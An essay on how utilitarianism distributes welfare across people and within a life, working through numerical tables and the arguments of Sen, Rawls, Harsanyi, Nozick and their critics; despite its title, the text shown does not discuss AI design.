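# How Utilitarianism Distributes Welfare Among People and Across a Life, and What This Means for AI Design

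## Total welfare, average welfare and the complaint about distribution

Utilitarianism is the moral theory that ranks outcomes by how much welfare they contain. Jeremy Bentham popularized it in the late eighteenth century, and John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick wrote its other classic accounts in the nineteenth. In its usual form, it adds up how well each person's life goes and ranks the outcome with the largest total highest. One very good life among several poor ones can have the same total as an even division, and much of the criticism of the theory starts from that fact. The question of distribution also arises within a single life, where the good years can be bunched together or spread out, and in engineering, since anyone who designs a machine to serve many people needs some rule for weighing one person's benefit against another's.

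Welfare, also called well-being or utility, is how well a person's life goes for that person. *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 1999) measures welfare over a whole lifetime and counts health, liberty, accomplishment and good relationships towards it, as well as pleasure. It distinguishes welfare from preference, because people can be irrational or badly informed, or can care about others more than themselves. Other utilitarians have defined welfare as pleasure alone, or as the satisfaction of desire. The problem of distribution arises on all these accounts, as long as one can put a number on welfare.

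Aggregation means combining the gains and losses of different people, or of different times, into one overall judgement. A social welfare function is a rule for doing this, which turns a list of individual welfare levels into a ranking of outcomes. Total utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the sum of those levels, and average utilitarianism by the sum divided by the number of people. Many other rules are possible. *Equality of What?* (Sen, 1979) distinguishes two utilitarian claims that can be held separately. The first is welfarism, the view that the goodness of a state of affairs depends only on the welfare in it. The second is that welfare should be combined by adding it. Someone who judges each outcome only by the welfare of its worst-off member accepts the first claim but not the second.

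A small example makes the differences visible. Three people can have one of three distributions of welfare:

| Option | First person | Second person | Third person | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 100 | 4 | 1 | 105 | 35 |
| Q | 49 | 36 | 9 | 94 | 31.3 |
| R | 25 | 25 | 16 | 66 | 22 |

P comes first on both rules, although two of the three people do much worse in it than in Q or R. (The entries are all square numbers, which keeps the arithmetic easy for rules that give weight to the square root of welfare.)

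The numbers in such a table measure welfare, though they are easy to misread as incomes. Extra money does less for people the more they already have, but MacAskill, Meissner and Chappell (2023) stress in *The Equality Objection* that a unit of welfare is by definition worth the same to whoever receives it, however well off that person already is. The 100 in the first row therefore already allows for any waste involved in giving a lot to one person. Anyone who finds P outrageous should check whether it still seems so after this correction, as it may well do.

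Adding along a row also assumes that a unit means the same for all three people. If we measured the third person's welfare on a scale ten times as fine, the entries in that column would become 10, 90 and 160, the totals would be 114, 175 and 210, and R would come first instead of last. Unless there is some fact about how one person's gain compares in size with another's, the ranking depends on an arbitrary choice of scales. Adding 1,000 to the first person's entry in every row changes no ranking, because the differences between the rows stay the same. So the total rule requires comparing gains and losses between people but, for a fixed group, not levels of welfare. A rule that ranks outcomes by the welfare of the worst-off person requires comparing levels instead, to identify that person.

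According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, the economist Kenneth Arrow rejected such comparisons, holding that we can only say whether a given person is better or worse off in one situation than in another. On that view, the table's three columns are separate rankings that can't be added together. Arrow also proved that no method of building a social ranking from individual rankings alone can meet a short list of modest conditions. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, argue that the most promising way around this result is to allow richer information about welfare, including comparisons between people. Utilitarians need those comparisons, and so do most of the critics who want to give extra weight to the worse off.

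### When the total and the average disagree

Maximizing total welfare and maximizing average welfare rank the options identically when every option has the same number of people. The average is the total divided by the number of people, and dividing every total by the same number doesn't change their order.

If a fourth person with a welfare of 10 joins P and the other three stay as they were, the total rises from 105 to 115 and the average falls from 35 to 28.75. The change is therefore an improvement under the total rule but a loss under the average rule, although nobody is worse off than before. Under the average rule, adding a person is an improvement only if their welfare is above the existing average, here 35. Under the total rule, their welfare only has to be above zero, the level of a life that is neither good nor bad for the person who lives it. For P, the two rules therefore disagree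 about every newcomer whose welfare is between 0 and 35.

The position of zero made no difference when we compared outcomes for the same three people, but it matters once we add a fourth. If lives at the level marked 20 were neutral, we would have to subtract 20 from every entry. P would then be 80, −16 and −19, with a total of 45, and adding the newcomer at −10 would lower the total to 35. A total utilitarian who compares populations of different sizes therefore needs to know which lives are worth living, as well as how gains compare.

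Each rule has an implication that its opponents consider disqualifying. The total rule favours 301 people at 1 over three people at 100, because their total is 301 rather than 300. If a welfare of 1 marks a life barely worth living, then for any population, however happy, the total rule favours some larger population whose lives are barely worth living. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion. The average rule avoids it, but can favour creating one miserable life over ten good ones. Adding one person at −10 to P lowers the average to 23.75, while adding ten people at 10 lowers it to about 15.8. *Population Ethics*, a chapter of the online textbook *Introduction to Utilitarianism*, reports that the average view has very little support among moral philosophers, while a growing number accept the total view, including the repugnant conclusion. Blackorby and colleagues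 would instead count only the welfare above some positive threshold, which avoids the repugnant conclusion but can also favour a few bad lives over many modestly good ones.

None of this answers the complaint about distribution. P, Q and R each involve three people, so dividing by three to get the average leaves their ranking unchanged. P still comes out ahead, and a critic who objects to how P distributes welfare has the same objection as before.

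### What "indirectly" means

The best-known statement of the complaint is in John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1999, first published in 1971). Rawls observed that for the utilitarian it does not matter, "except indirectly", how a sum of satisfactions is spread among individuals, any more than it matters how one man spreads his satisfactions over time. In both cases the correct distribution is whichever one yields the most. Equality only breaks ties, a provision Rawls took from Sidgwick. A utilitarian would therefore choose 35 for each person over P, because both total 105, but would choose 101, 4 and 1 over the equal shares, because that totals 106.

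Sen used the division of a cake to show how utilitarianism can favour equality indirectly. Each person gets more welfare from a bigger slice, but each extra mouthful adds less than the one before. Total welfare is highest when one more mouthful would add the same amount for everyone, because otherwise moving some cake to whoever would gain more from it would raise the total. If everyone turns cake into welfare in the same way, the best division gives everyone equal slices and equal welfare. So a utilitarian who doesn't care about equality as such will still often favour sharing resources out. Sen called this "egalitarianism by serendipity".

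When people differ, maximizing total welfare can favor an unequal split. Sen imagined a disabled person who gets half as much welfare from any given income as a "pleasure-wizard" does. Suppose, using numbers that are not Sen's, that the wizard's welfare is the square root of his income, the disabled person's is half the square root of hers, and there are 125 units of income to divide. An equal split gives them welfare of about 7.9 and 4.0, for a total of 11.9. The total is largest, at 12.5, when the wizard gets 100 units and she gets 25, giving them welfare of 10 and 2.5. She therefore receives less income because she gets less welfare from it. Sen acknowledged that utilitarians would give her the larger share if extra income would do more for her than for the wizard at the point of equal division, but his point was that nothing in the theory guarantees this.

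Something similar holds for liberty, rights and desert. On Rawls's account, utilitarians think the ordinary rules about these should be followed strictly because experience has shown that this usually produces the most welfare. The theory's only reason against violating the liberty of a few for a greater good shared by many is then that doing so rarely produces more welfare.

The other half of Rawls's sentence, about one man and his satisfactions over time, is less often discussed. Each row of the table can also represent the three thirds of one life. P then has a splendid youth and a bleak middle and old age, R's life is moderately good throughout, and the total rule ranks P's life well above R's. Rawls allowed that a person may quite properly accept a loss now for a larger gain later, and few would call that unjust, though some readers will doubt that P's life is better. He thought that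 utilitarians reach their view of society by extending this reasoning from one person to many, and he objected that this ignores the distinction between persons.

### Three complaints

The complaint that utilitarianism gets distribution wrong can mean at least three things, and a rule that addresses one of them may not address the others. A person can make any of the three complaints while accepting that welfare is what counts. Whether justice is about welfare at all, or about pay, rights and opportunities, is a further dispute, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on justice lists as a separate obstacle for utilitarians.

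One complaint is that the rule ignores who has what. MacAskill and colleagues give the case of 1,000 people who could all have a welfare of 45, or could be split into 500 at 80 and 500 at 20. The totals are 45,000 and 50,000, so the utilitarian prefers the split. The critic thinks the equal pattern has some value that the totals leave out, and Sen wrote that on a strict reading even the smallest gain in the sum would outweigh the most blatant inequality. The complaint can also be about what people are due. If the first and third persons in P change places, the total stays at 105, whatever either of them has done, deserved or been promised. A critic who thinks people should get what they are due might object to this exchange, though it would not bother a critic who cares only about the pattern.

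Another complaint is that the rule lets one person's gain make up for another's loss. Moving from Q to P gives the first person 51 and takes 32 from the second and 8 from the third. The total rises by 11, but no single person gains 11, and the two who lose get nothing in return. Rawls had this in mind when he doubted that people who regard one another as equals would agree to worse prospects for some merely because others gain more. The complaint does not depend on inequality. If P changed from 100, 4 and 1 to 1, 4 and 101, welfare would be about as unequal as before and the total would be one unit higher, but the first person would lose nearly everything. Preferring equality does not avoid the problem either. Moving from P to R takes 75 from the first person to give 21 to the second and 15 to the third, which also sets one person's loss against other people's gains.

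The last complaint is that many small gains can outweigh one person's large loss. If one person loses 50 and a thousand others gain a tenth of a unit each, the total rises by 50, and even smaller gains would raise it if enough people received them. Rawls combined this complaint with the one about offsetting when he wrote of sacrifices imposed on a few being outweighed by the larger sum of advantages that many enjoy. But one can hold either complaint without the other. A person might accept that a large gain to one can justify a smaller loss to another, and still deny that a thousand trivial gains add up to a reason for ruining somebody. That person would not object to choosing P over Q, because the first individual has the most at stake, a gain of 51, and the losses to others are smaller and few.

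## The case for adding up everyone's welfare equally

Utilitarians argue, against critics who say they neglect people's equal standing, that adding up everyone's interests is what equal concern amounts to. Jeremy Bentham's maxim, as Mill reported it, was that each person should count for one and nobody for more than one. The British philosopher Richard Hare used this maxim against opponents who stress a right to equal concern and respect. In *Rights, utility, and universalization*, Hare (1984) found it mysterious that they object to utilitarians giving equal weight to the equal interests of everybody, since doing so shows equal concern and leads straight to Bentham's formula.

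In the earlier table, moving from option Q to option P gives the first person 51 more units and takes a total of 40 from the other two. If a unit counts the same whoever gets it, P is better. Anyone who still prefers Q has to value a unit for the first person at less than about four-fifths of a unit for the others, and Hare could ask what the first person has done to deserve being counted for less. He also asked people to imagine themselves in each affected person's position in turn, with that person's preferences, and to settle on a judgement they could accept from every position.

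The argument moves from the claim that people matter equally to the claim that equal gains in welfare matter equally, with little defense of that step. A rule that ranks outcomes by the welfare of the worst-off person also treats people alike, since its ranking stays the same if any two people change places, but it gives no weight to gains for anyone else. A critic can therefore agree that people matter equally and deny that equal gains do. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, list Hare with Mill and Sidgwick among the utilitarians who took adding up welfare for granted, and credit the economist John Harsanyi with the first compelling arguments for it.

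### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

Harsanyi opened *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955) by granting that the old idea of social welfare as a sum of measurable, comparable utilities had not withstood economists' criticism. Abram Bergson had recommended replacing it with a social welfare function whose form each person could choose to fit their own value judgements. Harsanyi's theorem removes most of that freedom by showing that, given three premises about how individuals and society rank risky options, the function must be a weighted sum of individual utilities.

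The first premise is that each individual's ranking of lotteries satisfies the four axioms of expected utility theory. A lottery is an option that gives each possible outcome a definite probability. The first axiom is that people can compare any two lotteries. The second is that their comparisons are transitive, so if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. The third is that mixing the same chance of some third option into both A and B doesn't change which of them is better. The fourth is that any outcome, however good or bad, can be outweighed if its probability is small enough.

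We can then give each outcome a number such that the person prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected number (each outcome's number times its probability, added up). To find the numbers, we set the best outcome at 1 and the worst at 0. If a person is indifferent between a strawberry for sure and a lottery with a 70 per cent chance of the best outcome and a 30 per cent chance of the worst, the strawberry gets 0.7. Economists call these numbers von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, which we will shorten to "lottery utilities". The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, and a different choice would leave the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes unchanged.

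Harsanyi's second premise is that the social ranking of lotteries, the one an impartial moral judge would use, obeys the same axioms. His third, Pareto indifference, is that two lotteries are equally good socially if every individual is indifferent between them.

Take two people and write (2, 0) for an outcome that gives the first a lottery utility of 2 and the second 0. Compare a coin toss with a sure thing:

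| Option | Heads | Tails | First person's expected utility | Second person's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | 1 | 1 |
| Sure thing | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |

Both people are indifferent, so by the third premise the two options are equally good. By the second premise, the social value of the toss is the average of the values of its two results. Writing W for social value:

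W(1, 1) = ½W(2, 0) + ½W(0, 2)

Now set W(0, 0) at zero and compare a toss between (2, 0) and (0, 0) with a sure (1, 0). Again both people are indifferent, so W(1, 0) is half of W(2, 0). If we call W(1, 0) *a* and W(0, 1) *b*, then W(2, 0) is 2*a*, W(0, 2) is 2*b*, and W(1, 1) is *a* + *b*. The same method works for other numbers. A toss between (*x*, *y*) and (0, 0) gives each person the same prospects as a toss between (*x*, 0) and (0, *y*), so the value of (*x*, *y*) is the sum of what each person's share is worth alone:

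W(*x*, *y*) = *ax* + *by*

That is a weighted sum. Harsanyi tacitly assumed in his own proof that people's outcomes can be recombined freely. This proof also relies on that assumption, but Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that later proofs do not.

The additive form comes from the last comparison, which is between two coin tosses. In the first, both people win on the same side of the coin, and in the second they win on opposite sides. Each person's chances are the same either way, so Pareto indifference implies that the two tosses are equally good. Someone who thinks the first toss is better because the second is certain to leave one person with nothing has to reject the third premise.

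The premises so far don't make the weights *a* and *b* equal. Pareto indifference alone even allows a weight to be zero or negative. The weights are positive if we also assume that a lottery is better whenever it is better for someone and at least as good for everyone else. To make them equal, we also need to assume impartiality, meaning that two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of welfare. Suppose that 2 stands for the same level of welfare on both people's scales, and so does 0. Then (2, 0) and (0, 2) are equally good, so *a* equals *b* and W(2, 0) equals W(1, 1). Giving one person everything is therefore exactly as good as sharing equally, even though none of the premises is about equality or inequality. Critics of utilitarianism find this conclusion the hardest to accept.

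Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise, and that has unwelcome consequences. In an example from *The Equality Objection*, Abel and Beth can each have a welfare of 45 for certain, or they can toss a coin that gives one of them 80 and the other 20. The toss gives each an expected welfare of 50, and we are to suppose that both rationally prefer it. Someone who refuses the toss because it is bound to end unequally is acting against the interests of both, as they see them. The second premise has critics too, beginning with the economist Peter Diamond, who objected in 1967 that it makes a fair toss for a prize no better than handing the prize to one of the two people.

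### An equal chance of being anyone

Harsanyi had published another argument in 1953, and he later made its premises more explicit. In it, an observer must rank outcomes without knowing which person in them they will be, with an equal chance of being each one. Being Ann, for example, means having her tastes and character as well as her circumstances, so an observer who dislikes apples should still count an apple as a good thing to receive as Ann if Ann likes apples. Harsanyi assumed that the observer obeys expected utility theory and that, when imagining being a particular person, the observer ranks lotteries by how good they are for that person. He then took the morally better outcome to be the one this observer would prefer.

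With *n* people, the observer has a 1/*n* chance of being in each position, so the expected utility of an outcome is the average of the utilities in it. For a fixed group, the average ranks outcomes in the same order as the total. If we treat the entries in the earlier table as the observer's utilities, the observer chooses P and accepts a two-in-three chance of ending up with 4 or less.

The observer also has to compare people. Ann's lottery utilities represent how she ranks her own prospects, but not whether her best outcome is better than Bob's. The observer must judge how good it would be to be Ann in her best and worst outcomes, and do the same for Bob. These judgements determine how much each person's scale counts in the sum, so interpersonal comparisons enter the argument as the observer's preferences. Rawls later popularised a similar choice from ignorance, but he thought that people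 in that position should make the worst possible outcome as good as it can be.

### Whether lottery utilities measure welfare

Both theorems add up numbers that describe how people rank lotteries, or how good lotteries are for them, but utilitarians want to add up welfare. Sen objected that Harsanyi had done nothing to connect these numbers to welfare. In a 1977 reply to Harsanyi, quoted in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* (Fleurbaey and Mongin, 2015), he wrote that the aggregation theorem yields "only linearity". The economist John Weymark later set out the objection formally.

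Suppose we can measure welfare without lotteries, and each person's lottery utility turns out to be the square root of their welfare. These people are cautious, so they value a coin toss between a welfare of 4 and a welfare of 0 the same as a certain welfare of 1, although the toss has an expected welfare of 2. In the coin-toss example, a utility of 2 then stands for a welfare of 4, and a utility of 1 for a welfare of 1. Harsanyi's premises and impartiality still make (2, 0) and (1, 1) equally good, so one person at a welfare of 4 and another at 0 is exactly as good as both at 1. But a utilitarian must prefer the first, because its total welfare is 4 and the second's is 2. Utilitarianism is therefore false in this case, even though every premise holds. The premises instead lead to prioritarianism, the view that a benefit counts for more the worse off its recipient is. If the observer's utility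 is also the square root of welfare, the observer picks Q, because its utilities sum to 16, compared with 13 for P and 14 for R.

Weymark added that the axioms concern only how lotteries rank. Expected utilities record that ranking conveniently, but if they are all positive, their squares would record it equally well, and the social value would then no longer be a plain sum. He concluded that the appearance of a sum has no moral significance.

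Harsanyi's defenders could fill the gap by claiming that one prospect is better for a person than another exactly when its expected welfare is higher. Lottery utility would then rise in a straight line with welfare. The philosopher John Broome noted that this claim is implausible at first sight, because it makes a decent life for certain no better than an even chance of doubling its welfare or losing all of it. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk defend the claim indirectly, suggesting that impartiality forces everyone's utilities to depend on welfare in the same way, so there must be one correct attitude to risk for all, and neutrality is the most natural candidate. This defence seems weak, because if it is already surprising that everyone must share one attitude to risk, a mildly cautious attitude is no more surprising than a neutral one.

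Fleurbaey and Mongin try to close the gap formally. They start with a classical utilitarian who adds up welfare in cases without risk, and assume that this ranking can be extended to lotteries in a way that satisfies Harsanyi's premises. The ranking is then both a sum of welfare numbers and a weighted sum of lottery utilities. Given enough variety in the possible outcomes, the two sums can agree everywhere only if each person's welfare is a straight-line function of their lottery utility, so anyone who accepts the premises must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of welfare. But Sen could reject the assumption that the ranking can be extended. If each person's lottery utility is the square root of their welfare, no extension exists, because adding welfare favours 4 and 0 over 1 and 1 while the premises require indifference. Fleurbaey and Mongin think no utilitarian would want to reject the assumption,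 and they present the result as an answer to Sen rather than a proof of utilitarianism.

Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* (2017), doubts that there is a gap to close. Sen's objection requires a scale of welfare that exists independently of lotteries and fixes how large one improvement is compared with another. Greaves argues that the word "well-being", at least as people used it before decision theory, probably did not pick out any single such scale. Her analogy is the question of whether a cubic package that is twice as big needs a doorway twice as wide. Everybody can tell which of two packages is bigger, but ordinary usage leaves open whether "twice as big" refers to side length, face area or volume. On her account, Harsanyi chose one permissible way of making "well-being" precise and proved that utilitarianism, understood in that way,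 follows from his premises, so whether welfare is really something else is a question about what the word means.

A critic could answer by proposing another scale. The nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth proposed counting just-noticeable steps in happiness, and Ng uses this idea to compare people in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*. Another scale would use whatever physical quantity underlies happiness, such as the firing rate of certain neurons. Greaves replies that both scales assume welfare is happiness, and that equal numbers of steps or neural firings need not matter equally to the person, whereas the lottery scale at least reflects how much a change matters. She is tentative about the linguistic claim. Weymark (2005) had rejected an older defence of the lottery scale in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*. He granted that Broome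 and Mathias Risse had pointed to a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen overlooked, but denied that it gave a compelling moral reason to measure welfare by lotteries.

If Greaves is right, Harsanyi has shown that social value is a weighted sum of welfare, though Greaves accepts that equal weights need a further premise. The numbers in the table must then be read as lottery utilities. The first person's 100 implies that an even chance of that life or one at 0 is as good for that person as a sure life at 50. A critic who finds this gamble reckless is disputing the 100 and should enter a smaller number. A critic who would take the gamble for themselves but still objects to P must say which of Harsanyi's premises is false.

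After Sen and Weymark's criticism, Harsanyi still has a valid theorem about the form of the social ranking. Combined with impartiality, it implies that the amount a gain adds to social value can depend on how well off its recipient is, but not on how well off others are. This rules out valuing equality as a pattern. It also implies that anyone who accepts the premises must either be cautious about their own welfare and give extra weight to the worse off, or do neither. Someone who would take risks with their own welfare only when the expected gain is large therefore cannot consistently accept the premises and rank distributions by total welfare.

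Harsanyi also used a theorem that does not involve lotteries, which Marcus Fleming first proved in 1952. Its main premise is that when two outcomes differ only for two people, everyone else's level of welfare does not affect which outcome is better. Social value is again a sum, but the numbers added together stand for morally equivalent gains, so we must again ask how they relate to welfare. *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility* offers a result in Harsanyi's style for people who doubt the axioms about risk, since it assumes none of them.

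### Why adding welfare usually favours the poor

Sen's cake example relied on diminishing marginal utility, which means that each extra mouthful adds less welfare than the one before. A simple way to model this for money is to assume that welfare rises with the logarithm of income, so that every doubling of income adds the same amount of welfare. Suppose we take $1,000 from someone on $100,000 and give it to someone on $10,000. The recipient gains ln(11,000/10,000), about 0.0953, and the giver loses ln(100,000/99,000), about 0.0101. The gain is about nine and a half times the loss. Even if administration used up $890 of the $1,000, the remaining $110 would add slightly more welfare than the giver lost. If nothing is wasted and nobody works less as a result, further transfers keep raising total welfare until both people have $55,000.

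Venkatesh (2025), in *Utilitarianism Is a Form of Egalitarianism*, argues that utilitarians are egalitarians, partly because extra money generally does more for the poor than for the rich. Jeff Bezos would not notice an extra $500, a professor might spend it on a better hotel, and a factory worker in Bangladesh could use it to keep another child in school. Studies within countries find that self-reported well-being rises with income, but by less and less as people get richer, and health follows a similar pattern. Relative wealth also appears to matter, since people report lower well-being when those around them are richer, and this gives utilitarians a second reason to narrow the gap. Venkatesh treats these findings as suggestive, because people can misjudge their own lives and health is only part of welfare. Harry Frankfurt objected that an extra dollar may do more for someone just below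 an important threshold than for someone poorer, but Venkatesh thinks the data count against this as a general pattern.

The strength of the argument depends on how quickly the benefit of extra money falls as income rises. *The Equality Objection* restates the earlier choice, between 1,000 people at 45 and an even split at 80 and 20, as a choice between giving everyone $13,500 and giving half $50,000 and half $10,000. Put this way, the unequal option no longer looks clearly wrong. These figures imply that the benefit falls faster than it would on a logarithmic curve. On a logarithmic curve where $10,000 still gives a welfare of 20 and $50,000 gives 80, a welfare of 45 would take about $19,600, which makes the equal option look rather better.

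### People who gain little and people who gain enormously

The calculation assumed that both people get the same welfare from the same income, but in Sen's example the pleasure-wizard gets more than the disabled person. The total is then highest when the wizard gets twice as much money as the disabled person if the curve is logarithmic, or four times as much if it is the earlier square root.

Suppose instead that the disability uses up half of her income, so that $20,000 does for her what $10,000 does for him. If welfare rises with the logarithm of income, another dollar does equal good for either of them at equal incomes, so the total is highest when they get the same amount and she receives nothing towards her extra costs. If the benefit of a further dollar falls with the square of income, a steeper decline than in the logarithmic case, she should get about 41 per cent more money than he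 does. After the costs of her disability, that still leaves her with only 71 per cent of what he has to live on. So a utilitarian might favour her, favour him or treat them alike, depending on facts about disability and income that most people would not think relevant to whether she has a claim to help.

Utilitarians can reply that governments rarely know how well each person turns income into welfare. In the earlier division of 125 units of income, a split of 100 to 25 yields a total welfare of 12.5 if the larger share goes to the better converter but only 10 if it goes to the other person, an average of 11.25. An equal split yields about 11.9 either way. If we can't tell who the better converter is, we should divide equally. This is a good reason to distrust claims like Edgeworth's that different capacities for happiness justified the privileges of birth, talent and "the male sex". The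 argument helps less with Sen's example, because a disability is often easy to see.

Not everyone who is bad at converting income into welfare seems to have a claim to more income. Venkatesh describes a rich and powerful man whose migraines leave him with less welfare than the woman who cleans his office, although she has a thousandth of his wealth. Few people would cut her wages for his benefit, even in the name of equality. We may therefore sympathize with the disabled person in Sen's case partly because she starts with no more money than the other person. The problem remains, though, because adding up welfare equally can leave the disabled person with less.

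In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined the opposite extreme, a "utility monster" who gains far more from any sacrifice by others than they lose. Even with diminishing marginal utility, maximizing total welfare can mean giving the monster almost everything. Suppose 1,000 ordinary people and one monster share an income of $50,050,000, which is $50,000 each if divided equally. Everyone's welfare follows the logarithm of income, but the monster's is a million times as large at any given income. Total welfare is highest when the monster gets $50 million and everybody else gets $50. The monster's last dollar adds far less to its welfare than its first, but still as much as another dollar would add for someone living on $50.

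No known creature is like this, and a life with a million times the ordinary capacity for welfare is hard to imagine, so a utilitarian can reasonably say that our intuitions about it are unreliable. But the reason for giving the monster the money is the same as for moving $1,000 to the person on $10,000: the recipient gains more than the giver loses.

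## The objection that one person's gain does not repay another's loss

The ordinary people who lose welfare so that the utility monster can have more get nothing in return, and neither does the person on $100,000 who gives up $1,000 for someone poorer. Rawls, Nozick and the philosopher Thomas Nagel all thought that adding up welfare leaves out something important about such cases. Their objection is based on the separateness of persons, the claim that a gain to one person does not make up for a loss to another, even though a person's later gain can make up for their own earlier loss.

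Rawls set the objection out in *Justice as Fairness*, the opening chapter of *A Theory of Justice*. To extend prudence from one person to a whole society, he thought, utilitarians imagine an impartial spectator who feels everyone's desires as if they were the spectator's own, and who then satisfies this single system of desires as fully as possible. Making laws becomes much like running a business for the most profit. Rawls objected that this fuses many persons into one. We can state the argument in four steps:

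1. It can be reasonable to accept a loss now for a larger gain later, as when someone has a painful tooth treated.
2. This is reasonable because the person who bears the loss also receives the gain, which repays it.
3. When one person loses so that others can gain more, the loser gets no repayment. Society is not a further person who bears the loss and receives the gain.
4. So the fact that it is reasonable to maximize welfare within one life gives us no reason to maximize it across many lives.

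Nozick stated the third step most bluntly. He denied that there is any social entity with a good of its own, and wrote that a person sacrificed for others "does not get some overbalancing good from his sacrifice".

This conclusion only removes one argument for utilitarianism. To show that utilitarianism is false, a critic needs a stronger claim, such as that only a gain to the same person can justify a loss. McKerlie (1988), in *Egalitarianism and the Separateness of Persons*, quotes a 1970 passage in which Nagel found plausible the "extremely strict position" that there can be no compensation between persons. Nagel thought this position would lead us to put the worst off first, and to benefit better-off people only when those below them lose nothing. McKerlie complains that Nagel never explains how ruling out compensation leads to this priority for the worst off.

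In the earlier table, any move between two of the options leaves somebody with an unrepaid loss. Moving from P to Q, for example, hurts the first person, and moving back hurts the other two. A strict ban on such losses therefore protects whatever distribution we start with, including P. Rawls used the separateness of persons to support a form of equality, while Nozick used it to support rights that rule out most redistribution. Both could do so because each also relied on his own view of what people are entitled to. According to McKerlie, Sidgwick considered the difference between lives important enough to make egoism defensible, but did not think it supported equal distribution.

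### Whether every loss needs repayment

Chappell and Meissner (2023), in *The Separateness of Persons Objection*, point out that many arguments for utilitarianism, including Hare's appeal to equal concern and Harsanyi's aggregation theorem, do not involve treating society as one large person. A utilitarian who relies on these can accept all four steps. The argument might still trouble someone who relies on Harsanyi's impartial observer, who weighs different people's lives much as one person weighs their own prospects.

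Against the stronger claim, Chappell and Meissner reply that the people who benefit are also individuals with only one life each. A utilitarian can ask someone to accept a loss without claiming that they will be repaid. The utilitarian only denies that people can veto every arrangement that leaves them worse off. Almost everyone denies this, since anyone who supports taxing high incomes to help people in need accepts some losses without repayment. They cite the philosopher David Brink, who notes that Rawls's own view often requires such losses from the wealthy. In the table, the move from P to R leaves the first person worse off.

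Rawls answers that the first person was never entitled to 100. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, discusses Rawls's later defence of his view as a form of reciprocity, in which everyone should gain from social cooperation. Rawls measured those gains from an equal division of income and wealth. If we measured them from an existing unequal society, we would carry over the bargaining power that some people have because of past injustice.

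Suppose the entries in the table are shares of income and wealth, and an equal division would give each person 12. R is then better than equality for all three people, while P and Q leave the third person worse off than equality would. But if an equal division would give each person only 5, Q and R are both better than equality for everyone. Choosing R over Q then takes 24 from the first person and 11 from the second to give the third person 7 more, even though all three have already gained from cooperating under Q. So measuring from equality answers Brink's point in some cases but not in others. A utilitarian could also measure from whatever arrangement produces the most welfare, and say that nobody is entitled to more than their share under it.

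### Whether utilitarians treat people as containers

Some critics also object that utilitarians value welfare and treat people as interchangeable containers for it, a worry that would remain even if nobody had to be repaid. Peter Singer himself described the view this way, saying that it does not matter if one receptacle breaks so long as we can pour its contents into another without spilling any. Chappell and Meissner imagine Connie, who has enough anti-venom to save one of two poisoned people and calculates that total welfare will be the same whichever she saves. She seems to misunderstand what is at stake when she feels as indifferent as if she were choosing between a $20 bill and two tens.

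Chappell argues that a utilitarian need not be like Connie. On his version of the theory, Bob's welfare and Sally's welfare are two separate goods of equal weight. A utilitarian in her position should want to save Bob for his sake and Sally for hers, and should feel torn. He compares this person to an art lover who smothers a fire with one painting to save five others, and who thinks the sacrifice worthwhile but still regrets losing that particular painting. We can therefore weigh two goods against each other without thinking that one replaces the other.

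This seems a good answer to the charge that utilitarians must have the wrong attitude to people, but it doesn't change which option they choose. If the first and third persons in P changed places, Chappell's utilitarian would regret one person's loss and welcome the other's gain, but still rank the two outcomes equally.

Ikeda (2010), in *ロールズの功利主義批判と「人格の区分の重視」*, reads Rawls's objection as mainly about how we justify moral principles, so it doesn't depend on feelings. On this reading, utilitarians think of people as equal containers that an imaginary administrator fills with satisfaction. Ordinary morality instead allows each person to ask for a justification that makes sense from their own point of view. Telling the third person in P that the total is higher gives them a reason, but perhaps not one they could accept.

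This demand for justification to each person seems to be the part of the objection that survives. Brink contrasted utilitarians with contractualists in *The separateness of persons, distributive norms, and moral theory* (1993). Utilitarians are impartial in that they count everyone's interests and favor the larger sum, so a majority can in effect outvote an individual. Contractualists, who judge principles by whether people could agree to them, look for something closer to unanimity.

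That is hard to turn into a rule, because no result will suit everybody when interests conflict. Nagel later suggested choosing the result that is least unacceptable to the person who finds it most unacceptable. If we measure unacceptability by how badly off people are, R is the best option in the table, since its worst-off person has 16. If we instead measure it by how much each person loses compared with their best option, P is the best, since the largest loss is 32 in P, 51 in Q and 75 in R. So taking each person's point of view seriously does not by itself favour the worst off, and Rawls needed a further argument to reach that conclusion.

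### Rawls's choice behind a veil of ignorance

Rawls asked what principles people would agree on if they did not know who they were. In his "original position", free and equal people choose principles for the basic structure of their society, which includes its constitution and its main economic and social institutions, such as markets, property and the family. They are not concerned with one another's interests. A veil of ignorance hides their class, talents, psychological tendencies and even their idea of a good life, which makes the choice fair because nobody knows enough to favour themselves.

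People who don't know what they will want can't easily compare societies by the welfare they would get in them, so Rawls had them compare primary goods instead. These are useful whatever a person's plan of life, and they include rights, liberties, opportunities, income and wealth. He argued that people in this position would choose two principles. The first requires equal basic rights and duties. The second allows social and economic inequalities only if they benefit everyone, and in particular the least advantaged. The requirement to benefit the least advantaged is called the difference principle, and it favours the arrangement that makes their prospects as good as possible. Basic liberties come first, so a society may not trade them for higher incomes.

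Unlike Harsanyi, Rawls gave his parties no probabilities, since they have no evidence for estimating them. He thought they would then judge each arrangement by the worst position they might end up in. They are choosing for their whole lives, and some arrangements have outcomes they could hardly accept, which aren't worth risking for further advantages they could do without.

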